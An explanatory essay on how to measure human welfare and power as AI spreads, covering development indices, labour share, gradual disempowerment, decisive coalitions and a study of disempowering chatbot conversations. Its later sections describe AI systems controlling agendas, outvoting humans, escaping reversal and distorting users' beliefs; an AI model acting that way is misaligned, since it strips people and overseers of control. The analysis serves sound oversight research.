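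If everyone in a country had Benin's average income and AI then made one person in every 100 a hundred times richer, the country's ordinary HDI would rise by about 6%. Its inequality-adjusted HDI would fall by about 14%, although nobody had become poorer. This is because UNDP multiplies the income score by the geometric mean of people's incomes divided by their ordinary average, which here is 1.047/1.99, or 0.53, and that reduction outweighs the rise in average income. A fall could be right if the newly rich used their money to buy elections, but the formula would give the same fall if they took no part in politics.

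UNDP acknowledges that the adjusted index also doesn't capture overlapping disadvantages. The data on health, schooling and income come from different sources, so the index can't show whether the people with little schooling are also the ones who die young.

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster's method avoids this problem by starting with individual households. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) applies it to 108 countries. Interviewers check whether each household is deprived on ten indicators. Undernourishment, a child's death, too little schooling and a child out of school each have a weight of 1/6. Six living-standards indicators, such as electricity and clean water, each have a weight of 1/18. A household counts as poor if the weights of its deprivations add up to at least 1/3. A family that cooks with wood, has no electricity and shares a toilet scores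 3/18, or 1/6, so it is not counted as poor. If a daughter leaves school at ten, the family's score rises to 1/3, and everyone in it counts as poor.

The index is then

share of people who are poor × average share of deprivations among the poor

Suppose 30% of a population is poor and the average poor person has 50% of the weighted deprivations. The index is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If some of the poor get electricity and clean water and the average falls to 40%, the index drops to 0.12. If all of them are still poor, a count of poor people would not change.

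In the 2026 edition, 1.2 billion of 6.3 billion people, or 18.9%, are poor. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) puts the increase since the previous edition at 51.5 million, of which 15.8 million comes from updated population estimates in countries without new surveys. Making one person in 100 richer would leave this index unchanged, which seems right for a measure of who is left out. The index would also miss most of what AI does in rich countries, where almost every household already has electricity and clean water.

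The Alkire-Foster method doesn't require those items. A government could count people as deprived if they had nobody to confide in, could not see a human doctor within a month, had lost their work against their will, or could not get a person to review an AI system's decision about them. The average for each problem might look tolerable even if the same tenth of the population had all four, and the method would reveal that overlap.

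### Asking people what they can do

Health economists have measured capability more directly. Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and Joanna Coast presented a short questionnaire, ICECAP-A, in *Development of a self-report measure of capability wellbeing for adults* (2012). It covers five things: feeling settled and secure, having love, friendship and support, being independent, achieving and making progress, and having enjoyment. For each, people choose one of four statements about how far they are able to have it. Researchers combine the answers into a score from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability), using weights based on a survey of the British public.

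The healthy man who lost his job at 50 might score lower for achievement and security, and the woman in the residential home would probably score lower for independence. This is an advantage over DALYs. But none of the five questions is about political influence. Someone with an AI companion might also say they can have plenty of love and support, since the question doesn't require these to come from people.

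ICECAP-A also brings back the problem of adaptive preferences, because people judge their own options. A man who has not tried to make a friend for ten years may be wrong about whether he could. Asking what people can do is still better than asking only how satisfied they are, because it at least prompts them to think about what else is possible.

### How UNDP and MIT have applied the idea to AI

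UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* was about AI, and it emphasised people's choices over the technology's achievements. According to a summary by Zoundi, who works in the office that produces these reports, it recommends an economy in which people work with AI instead of competing against it, human agency at every stage from design to use, and modern schools and health services.

The numbers that came with it fit that aim less well. In UNDP's global survey, 20% of people already used AI, and about two-thirds expected to use it in education, health or work within a year. *Human development has slowed but AI could save us all* (Davies, 2025) reports that 60% expected it to affect their employment positively. These figures measure people's use of AI and their hopes for it, but not the options they have. A nurse counts as a user whether she could refuse her hospital's AI system or would lose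 her job for refusing. The 2026 edition turned to the environment, and its new index measures people's relationship with nature.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have come closer to testing how AI affects people's abilities. Their paper *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI* describes an October 2025 workshop of 80 experts from over 40 institutions. The experts wanted tests of whether AI helps people think critically and make informed decisions, learn skills instead of losing them, and have healthy relationships. They drew up 26 categories of risk and 24 of opportunity, and wrote scenarios with examples of good and bad model behaviour.

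Such tests would be fast and cheap, and developers could run them before releasing a model. But they assess only the model's answers. A chatbot might give hints instead of solutions in every test, and a real student could still learn nothing because she switched to one that gives solutions. The workshop's plan also includes collecting data from real use, which would be necessary to find out whether people's abilities had changed.

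### When doctors get used to AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspicious areas on the screen. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the following three months, they used AI for some examinations, and found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it.

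That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 to 105. The obvious explanation is that doctors who were used to AI pointing things out looked less carefully without it, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres also did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the system arrived. Either AI made up for only part of the skill they had lost, or the patients or working conditions had changed. The study makes loss of skill plausible, but a trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, then tested them all without it, would be much better evidence.

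All of this is consistent with the Swedish breast screening trial, which didn't test how well radiologists who had got used to AI could read mammograms without it.

If the doctors did lose skill, whether anyone is worse off depends on what the doctors can now do with the tools they will actually have. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars, and few of them have lost anything they value. If AI were always available and doctors using it found more adenomas than they used to find alone, patients would be better off. The doctors would still have lost the ability to notice when the system was wrong and to carry on when it failed. A hospital could measure how well doctors perform with and without AI by having them do a random sample of examinations without it and publishing both detection rates. A widening gap would show growing dependence only if the unaided rate was also falling, because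 better AI would also widen the gap.

Other measures would detect this sort of loss late or not at all. Hospital output might rise, patients would have no reason to report lower satisfaction, and any extra cancer deaths would come years later.

People could lose social skills in the same way. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, point out that someone who sees less of other people because of AI may not feel lonely at first but may gradually get worse at connecting with them. They describe an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which people who spent three weeks with a more flattering chatbot became less satisfied with meeting people in person. This result doesn't show that they lost social skills, but a survey of loneliness alone could have missed the drop in satisfaction.

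### Who writes the list, and who sets the weights

Critics ask what entitles a philosopher to decide which ten capabilities matter to everyone. Nussbaum answers that her list is open to revision, that each country can specify the details, and that people are free not to use the options on it, such as taking part in politics. Sen nevertheless refused to endorse a fixed list, and argued in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004) that the choice of capabilities should depend on public discussion and on what the list is for.

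AI makes Sen's caution about a fixed list more persuasive. Nussbaum's list includes the right to seek employment, which is important where people need wages to live. If machines did nearly all the work and everyone had a good income, people might reasonably disagree about whether it still belonged. But public discussion cannot settle everything, because the people taking part may have adapted to the losses they are discussing. It would help to agree on a list now, while most people still remember doing the things on it themselves, and to record the reasons if a later government removes an item.

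Choosing the weights causes as much trouble as choosing the list. The economist Martin Ravallion showed in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that the HDI's formula implies very different values for the same thing, despite its seemingly neutral equal weights for health, education and income. Under the 2025 limits, one more year of life expectancy raises Benin's HDI as much as about $355 of extra annual income per person, compared with about $4,400 in Estonia. The index therefore values a year of life much less in the poorer country, as Jones and Klenow's main version does. In Brunei, no amount of extra income could make up for losing a year, because income there is already above the index's upper limit.

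Ruan and colleagues propose a broader set of measures for AI, covering physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. They admit that they have not used data to calibrate the weights given to these areas, and they say the public should have a say in them. They also want safeguards that prevent gains in one area from making up for an unacceptable loss in another. These safeguards are close to Nussbaum's minimum levels. They make the choice of weights matter less, though someone still has to set each minimum.

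### Options that nobody takes

The hardest practical problem is that statisticians can see what people do but not what else they could have done. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 people with minor symptoms ask a chatbot. They may prefer it to a doctor, or they may have learned that no doctor will see them.

*Measuring Empowerment in Practice* (Alsop and Heinsohn, 2005) separates whether a choice exists, whether people use it, and whether they get what they chose. Here, researchers would find out whether clinics still accept such patients, how many people ask for an appointment, and how many of those get one. If 950 of the 1,000 who ask see a doctor within a week, the 9,000 who don't ask probably have the option too. If only 100 do, many of those 9,000 may have stopped trying. The people who ask could still be unusually rich or persistent, so a better test is to pick patients at random and pay them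 to try to book an appointment. Making doctors work without AI for a day is a similar test.

Some options are harder to test because their value depends on what everyone else does. A student can refuse to use AI, and an experimenter could pay her to do so for a term. If all her classmates use it, she may get worse marks and miss a university place. She is formally free to refuse, but refusing hurts her chances far more than it would if half the class refused with her. An experimenter who tested one student at a time would not see that difference.

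## The case for measuring human power directly

A student who would lose out by refusing AI on her own might do better to organise her classmates or persuade the university to change how it marks their work. Both require influence over a shared decision. Nussbaum's list covers this kind of influence, but none of the statistics described so far measures it. Some researchers want to measure it directly because people could lose it while their incomes and health were improving, and might then have no way to protect those gains.

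### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though not automatically. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and partly because they need people to function. A chain of coffee shops needs staff, and customers with wages to spend. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out its orders. A custom needs people to pass it on, so one that badly harms its followers tends to die out.

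AI could remove that need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly every mental task, people may have much less work to move to. Companies that keep humans in charge of every decision will lose business to those that don't, and governments will feel similar pressure from rival states. Humans could therefore lose power through a series of individually sensible decisions to hand over tasks, even if nobody plans a takeover and no AI system seeks power.

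People's influence would then shrink, even if their formal rights stayed the same. A strike does little harm to an employer who can replace the strikers with software. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. One with automated security forces doesn't have to worry that its soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens.

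Even a healthy state might not protect people from an economy that no longer needed them. If it taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, its citizens would depend on a state that didn't depend on them, and the companies could spend some of their profits lobbying to change the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative" disempowerment, people remain well off but have less and less say. In "absolute" disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them, which could end in human extinction.

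The most doubtful step in the argument is that states will ignore people they no longer need. Many countries look after pensioners who no longer work, though pensioners can vote and have relatives who do work. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a strong democracy, perhaps because it had elections and independent courts long before it found the oil. Good institutions can evidently outlast some of the conditions that helped to create them. But Norway still needs its people for almost everything except oil revenue, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs them at all. Nobody can yet say how likely states are to ignore people in that position, but it is plausible enough that governments should want to know whether it has begun.

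### What Kulveit and colleagues would count

They propose separate indicators for each of the three systems.

| System | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour share; AI share of GDP; fraction of major company decisions that AI systems mainly make; amount that AI systems spend without supervision; division of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that people mainly created; number and depth of relationships between people and AI; changes in how ideas spread; ability of AI models to move people emotionally, write persuasively or create ideologies |
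| Politics | Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it; role of AI in legal work, policymaking and security forces; effectiveness of elections and other democratic mechanisms in changing outcomes |

They also want to track how a loss of human power in one system spreads to another, for example through AI's role in lobbying. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, aims to gather such indicators.

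National accounts would need a new category to show AI's share of GDP. They divide most income between labour and capital, so they count the money AI systems earn for their owners together with farm profits and office rent. AI's share of GDP could still badly understate its role, because AI is cheap. If people and AI each did half of a country's tasks, but AI's work cost a hundredth as much, AI's share of spending would be about 1%. This is a realistic problem, given how fast Korinek and McKelvey found AI prices to be falling. The share of tasks or decisions handled by AI would be more informative, though statisticians would have to agree on what counts as one decision.

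Of these indicators, the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms comes closest to measuring influence directly. Political scientists could check whether policies that most voters support become law more often than policies that most voters oppose. But they would see the same pattern if AI systems had persuaded voters to want whatever the government was going to do, which is one reason to track culture as well as politics.

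### The labour share

The labour share is the only economic indicator in the table with a long official history. It is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest goes mostly to profits, rent and interest. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) describes it as a barometer of whether labour or capital has the upper hand.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labor share at 52.8% for American businesses outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in a speech that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

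Another series covers the whole economy, and measures employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which in theory equals GDP. That share fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Angelo (2026), in *The 45-year decline of the middle class costs you $12,000 a year*. A year later it was 49.6%, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which reports that the share is on track to be below half for 2026 as a whole. That would be the first time since 1929, the first year on record, when it was 49.5%, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED table *Shares of gross domestic income*.

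Kulveit and colleagues say the American labour share has been stable at around 60% for over a century, and they use this as evidence that the economy still runs on human work. That stability is hard to reconcile with either series. If the share has been falling since 2001, most of the decline came before AI could do much of anyone's job.

Economists have other explanations for the long fall in the labour share. GDN Online mentions weaker trade unions and globalisation. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, points to housing. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose by 68% and rental income by 92%. Rental income includes the rent that homeowners would receive if they let out their own homes, so a rise in it can lower the labour share without employers gaining power over workers. But rent is too small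 a part of national income to explain most of the fall. S&P Global (2026) reports that AI has been a leading contributor since the pandemic, partly because companies are investing so much in data centres, and the returns go largely to shareholders.

A falling labour share doesn't have to mean lower pay. If national income rises from $100 to $150 per person and pay rises from $60 to $75, the labour share falls from 60% to 50% even though workers earn a quarter more. But in the year to the second quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that US output per hour rose by 2.2% while hourly pay, after inflation, fell by 0.1%.

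Even a perfectly measured labour share would be an imperfect sign of influence. Refuse collectors earn a tiny fraction of national income, but residents notice within days if they strike. Labour income includes chief executives' salaries but not the dividends that support a retired nurse. Workers in a dictatorship could receive 65% of national income and have no say in how the country is run. Rising wages can also be falsely reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

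A fall to 30% would still be strong evidence that businesses needed people much less than before. A change of one or two points is weak evidence about AI and even weaker evidence about who makes decisions.

### Who can win a vote

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at RAND, take a more direct approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its main concept is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can get their way if they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

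Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways AI could reduce human agency. It could replace humans in making decisions, join them as a member of the deciding group, or control which options they can consider.

In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members who agree can win, so there are ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three people from five. The table shows what happens to these coalitions as AI systems replace human members.

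| Committee | Three humans | Two humans, one AI | One human, two AIs | Three AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 humans, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

With three humans and two AIs, only one of the ten three-member coalitions is all human, so humans can win without an AI's vote only if all three agree. After one more replacement, humans can no longer win without an AI's vote, and the three AIs can outvote them by voting together. A headcount would show the human share of the committee falling by 20 percentage points with each replacement, but the first replacement already removes six of the ten ways for humans to win by themselves.

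The minimal coalitions have three members in every row, so measuring their size would miss the change. Their size is more useful when a committee shrinks. If a committee goes from five humans to three because AI now does part of the work, the minimal coalitions shrink from three people to two. They are still all human, but fewer people have to agree, and if only one person remains, that person decides everything.

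The count can also understate the power of AI members. Suppose the two AIs on a committee with three humans are copies of the same model and always vote alike. If each human votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, the AIs lose only if all three humans oppose them, which happens one time in eight, so they win 87.5% of votes. On a committee of five independent members, each would be on the winning side about 69% of the time. Anyone who uses these metrics should therefore record which AI members share a model or a supplier.

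Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The number of coalitions means little unless we know who belongs to them. A single coalition would be alarming if it consisted of one AI system or a few of them. But a jury that has to be unanimous also has just one minimal coalition, all 12 jurors, and nobody thinks that jurors have lost their power.

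In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse such a loss. The AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be slow and expensive. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider setting a minimum number of humans in decisive coalitions for areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to check whether they could still return to human decision-making.

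### Power over the agenda

Control over the agenda is the hardest of the three routes to detect. Suppose five human councillors can afford to build only one of a clinic, a school and a park. No AI has a vote, so all ten minimal coalitions are human. An AI system only sets the agenda for their meeting. The councillors first choose between two of the projects, then between the winner and the third.

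| Number of councillors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Clinic | School | Park |
| 2 | School | Park | Clinic |
| 1 | Park | Clinic | School |

The council prefers the clinic to the school by three votes to two, the school to the park by four to one, and the park to the clinic by three to two. Suppose it votes on two options first, and the winner then faces the third. If it starts with the school and the park, the clinic wins in the end. If it starts with the park and the clinic, the school wins, and if it starts with the clinic and the school, the park wins. An AI system with access to the councillors' preferences can therefore get any of the three results by choosing the order, even though humans cast every vote and vote sincerely.

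The AI would have even more control if it drew up the shortlist. With ten possible projects, the councillors could compare 45 pairs. If the AI shows them only two projects, it has in effect settled the other 44 comparisons, and the councillors may never learn which projects it left out.

Counting votes at a meeting doesn't show how the options were chosen. Researchers would also have to record who can propose an option, how often people add one that the AI didn't suggest, and how often such an option wins. Even if people rarely add options, or those options rarely win, the reason may be that the AI's suggestions were good. To check, researchers could ask people to list their own options for a random sample of decisions before they see the AI's list.

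### Power over other people

Dividing decision-makers into humans and AIs also leaves out conflicts among humans. If all five members of the committee worked for the same AI company, every minimal coalition would still be entirely human. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes an index that compares the power of groups involved with AI, such as technology companies, academia and civil society.

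Kim and colleagues build on Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B wouldn't otherwise do. Later critics added the power to keep a subject off the agenda and the power to shape what people want. Their proposed index would combine several dimensions of power: its bases, means, scope and degree. Kim and colleagues hope it will give governments and the public a simple figure to follow, as the Human Development Index did for development.

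The index is so far a framework without scores. The proposal is to choose its indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. This should stop the most senior expert from dominating. But some of the experts would come from technology companies, which have an interest in how the index measures their power, so the choice of experts would matter a great deal.

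Kim and colleagues also limit the index to power that one group exercises over another, excluding abilities it has but might not use. This seems a serious limitation for judging AI. If the manager of the residential home could turn away visitors whenever she liked, the residents would depend on her goodwill even if she had never done so. A company that could switch off a country's hospital software would have the same kind of power, even if it never used it.

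### Measuring control mathematically

Researchers in machine learning have tried to define power precisely enough to calculate it. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens to it next. If A is the agent's action and S is the situation that follows,

empowerment = max I(A; S)

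where I is the amount of information, in bits, that the action carries about the result, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. When each action has a certain result, this is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about.

Suppose the woman in the residential home can choose among eight ways of spending the afternoon, and the staff reliably arrange whichever she picks. Her empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the staff take all the residents to the lounge regardless of what they ask for, her empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero. It would be zero even if the lounge were very pleasant, so this measure falls when people lose power, even if they are comfortable.

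Empowerment can be absurdly high, though, for someone who doesn't understand their options. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, gives the example of an AI that hands you a remote control for the universe without telling you what the buttons do. If the remote had 1,024 buttons with different effects, your empowerment would be 10 bits, but you could not use the remote to get anything you wanted.

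POWER, a measure that Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, brings in goals. It is roughly the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do if it pursued each of them as well as possible. In a simple version, an agent picks one of n outcomes, and the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of them is then worth, on average,

n / (n + 1)

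With one outcome available, POWER is 0.5. With eight, it is 0.89.

Averaging over goals makes sense for an AI system whose goals nobody knows, but it can be badly misleading for a real person. Suppose the woman wants only to see her daughter this afternoon, and the staff forbid that but allow the other seven choices. Her POWER falls only from 8/9 (0.889) to 7/8 (0.875), although she has lost everything she wanted.

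*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) avoids this problem. It considers a person who takes advice from an AI, and sets four conditions for a measure of power in that situation. First, the measure must not depend on a range of hypothetical goals, because the person has their own. Second, it must reflect the ability to change outcomes, so that someone who will do well whatever they choose doesn't count as powerful for that reason. Third, the AI's power must be exactly zero if its messages have no effect, and must equal that of an agent acting directly if the person always obeys. Fourth, the person's loss must be expressible as a single number, the gap between what they could have attained at the start and what they actually attain. If a man could originally have reached 10 on a scale of his own aims, and he reaches 7 after a year of following a chatbot's advice, his loss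 is 3.

All these definitions work best in games and simulations, where a researcher can list every action and its result, which nobody could do for a country. The definitions that measure individuals also work poorly for democracy. In an election with a million other voters, each equally likely to vote either way, one person's vote decides the result about once in 1,250 elections. A measure of individual control would therefore give every citizen of a healthy democracy a score close to zero, and the score would hardly fall if someone abolished elections. Moon and Boudreaux's coalitions suit politics better because voters have power mainly as a group. The individual measures seem more useful for questions such as how far a patient can change her treatment by objecting to it.

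### Does using AI mean losing power?

Many proposed indicators count how much AI people use or how many decisions it makes. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* clearly states the main objection, which is that such counts don't distinguish uses that give people power from uses that take it away. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they might have lost control of their software, or they might be building things they never could have before. Boudreaux, who warns about the loss of human agency, told RAND that his own has grown in many ways because he can now make apps and simulations. Kulveit and colleagues list the difficulty of distinguishing these uses among their open research questions.

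Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate a task may keep the right to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Suppose two towns let AI plan all their bus routes. One still employs planners who could take over next month, and its council sometimes rejects a route. The other dismissed its planners and signed a contract that forbids changes for ten years. The AI share of planning is 100% in both, but only the second town has given up control. Statisticians could therefore ask, for each important use of AI, who could stop it and how long that would take.

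Another suggestion is to interview people about how they use AI and whether they feel in control. This would add detail that usage figures lack, though people might not notice that they are gradually losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) instead looks for disempowerment in real conversations with AI. Researchers could also test whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who has a particular picture in mind and can produce it has more control than one who types a request and picks the best of 20 results. One reader of the post drew a comparison with the piano, which lets people make music they could never sing and does what the player expects.

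RAND suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations about welfare claims, 50 of them wrong, and officials correct 40, an override rate of 4%. The next year they correct only eight, and the rate falls to 0.8%. If the system now makes just ten mistakes, officials are as careful as before and still catch 80% of them. If it still makes 50, they catch only 16% and have largely stopped checking.

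Planted errors would distinguish careful officials from careless ones, which a count of approvals cannot do. A tester adds, say, 100 clearly wrong recommendations, counts how many the officials catch, and withdraws the rest before they affect anyone. Careful officials would catch about 80, and careless ones about 16. Airports already run a similar test by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage.

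Testing officials with planted errors has limits, as another reader of the post pointed out. Testers tend to plant the kinds of error they already expect, so officials could do well and still miss unfamiliar ones. An official may also spot a mistake but say nothing for fear of liability, or report it to a department that takes six months to respond. A better test would continue until someone reversed the decision, and would record how long that took. Testers could also delete a good option from an AI's shortlist and see whether anyone asked for it, since officials who catch every wrong recommendation may still overlook what the AI left out.

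## Would measures of welfare show a loss of human power?

Planting errors and deleting options takes time, and officials may resent the tests. Governments could skip these tests if a serious loss of power soon lowered the figures they already collect, such as incomes, life expectancy and life satisfaction. Kulveit and colleagues think it might not. In what they call relative disempowerment, prosperity could make the loss hard to notice.

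Others accept that welfare could stay high after people lose power but doubt that the loss would matter. If power is worth having only for what it brings, people who lose it but keep everything it brought are no worse off. The case for measuring power separately therefore depends on whether welfare can stay high after such a loss, and on whether the loss would still make people worse off.

### How prosperity could hide the loss

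As wages shrink, people might live on dividends or state payments and still buy more than ever. Meanwhile, a growing share of the economy could serve AI operations, such as vast computing centres built for purposes that people neither chose nor understand. GDP would include the cost of building them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in government. Crime and petty corruption might fall and public services improve, while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law was.

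For culture, they draw a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools and digital media have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Anyone who counted only artworks and audiences would conclude that these cultures were gaining influence.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) helps explain why ordinary statistics could miss the change. An AI assistant can leave every good outcome available to a bystander while reducing the bystander's own influence over whether it happens. For example, the woman in the residential home may still spend most afternoons in the garden, but only because the staff choose to take her. A list of the places she goes would be unchanged, but her empowerment, in the mathematical sense, would be close to zero.

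### Whether a comfortable loss matters

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is well aligned, meaning roughly that it does what people want. He thinks refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He cares whether the decisions are good for people, or are what people would have wanted. He also expects that a gradual loss of human power would leave time to understand the problem and respond, with AI's help.

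One reader of *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* brings up Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people live extremely well but have no power over the AI "Minds" that run everything, and asks whether these people are empowered, pets, or both. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours accepts that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, but worries more that people will hand over control unintentionally, in a way few would endorse.

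One reply is that a life can be good but insecure. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. On this view, a kind master who never interferes still dominates his slaves, because he could start at any time. Suppose whoever controls a country's AI systems treats people well now, but there is a 2% chance each year that this will stop. The chance of good treatment lasting 50 years would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Welfare statistics could look excellent every year until the good treatment ended. People who can replace their rulers can also end up with bad ones, but they have a way to remove them.

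Davidson's hope of responding as problems emerge also assumes that people will still be able to respond. Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore it. They treat people's current influence separately from the chance of losing it permanently. A fall in welfare that came after people's last chance to restore their influence would be too late to serve as a warning.

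Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power, because humans would own the companies and could have AI invest their income for them. He considers it much more likely that a few people would end up with most of the power, but that would still leave most people without any. Someone who lives entirely on dividends depends on the state to protect her property, because she can't earn back lost savings as a worker can.

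Others think self-government is part of a good life, whatever it leads to. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) treats the ability to direct one's own life, including deciding what to believe and whom to love, as essential to being human. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) discusses a similar objection, that experts who choose an AI system's values would be imposing them on everyone else. Its example is a self-driving car that will not exceed a certain speed. The car doesn't order the passenger to slow down, but if limiting the speed is coercion, the people who set the rule are coercing the passenger. Two countries could have the same speed limit and the same number of accidents, even if voters chose the limit in one and a car company chose it in the other. Someone who values self-government for its own sake will think the country where voters chose is better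 off in one respect.

### A country where everything improves except power

Suppose that in some country, income and consumption per person rise from $10,000 to $30,000 a year. The risk of dying halves at every age below 80, starting from the death rates in the earlier life table. Average life satisfaction stays at 7. People still vote and go to work, but AI systems settle every policy regardless of the election result and redo everyone's work overnight, so nothing would change if everyone stopped voting and working.

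| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Consumption-equivalent welfare (before = 100) | 100 | more than 300 |
| Life expectancy | 63.6 years | 75.5 years |
| Healthy life expectancy | 54.3 years | 62.8 years |
| Average life satisfaction | 7 | 7 |
| WELLBYs in an average lifetime | 445 | 528 |
| Human Development Index (education score fixed at 0.6) | 0.654 | 0.761 |
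| Lifetime utility inferred from the value of a life | | probably rises, unless people expect the good times to end |
| Questions about purpose, independence and achievement | | may fall, if people realise that their work is pointless |
| Nussbaum's political control over one's environment | present | gone |
| Labour share | 60% | still 60%, if employers keep paying full wages |
| Expert ratings of democracy | high | fall, if the experts notice |
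| Decisions that people can win without an AI's agreement | some | none |

The money and health measures all improve. Even total WELLBYs rise by almost a fifth, because people live longer at the same level of satisfaction. The multidimensional poverty index would probably also improve, since families could afford electricity and clean water. Only the measures of influence itself are certain to fall, and the labour share might not be one of them.

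Ratings of democracy fall in between. The best-known come from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that has drawn on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. The index covers free and fair elections, freedom of speech and association, the rule of law, and checks on the government by parliament and the courts. The imagined country could do well on nearly all of these. But the index also requires elected officials to hold power in practice, so experts who knew that ministers signed whatever the AI systems wrote should lower their scores. Experts who didn't know this would probably score the country highly.

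The example shows that welfare figures can stay high after people lose power, but it doesn't show that they would. It assumes that satisfaction holds steady, and real people might be miserable. Finding out what tends to happen requires evidence about real people.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* is the largest study of individuals. Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

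If someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI model might convince him that the forest is only scrubland, pressure him into caring less about nature, or write a public comment for him that doesn't express his view.

Transcripts rarely reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment, as none, mild, moderate or severe.

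| What could go wrong | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI supports a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Borrowed value judgments | The user regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |
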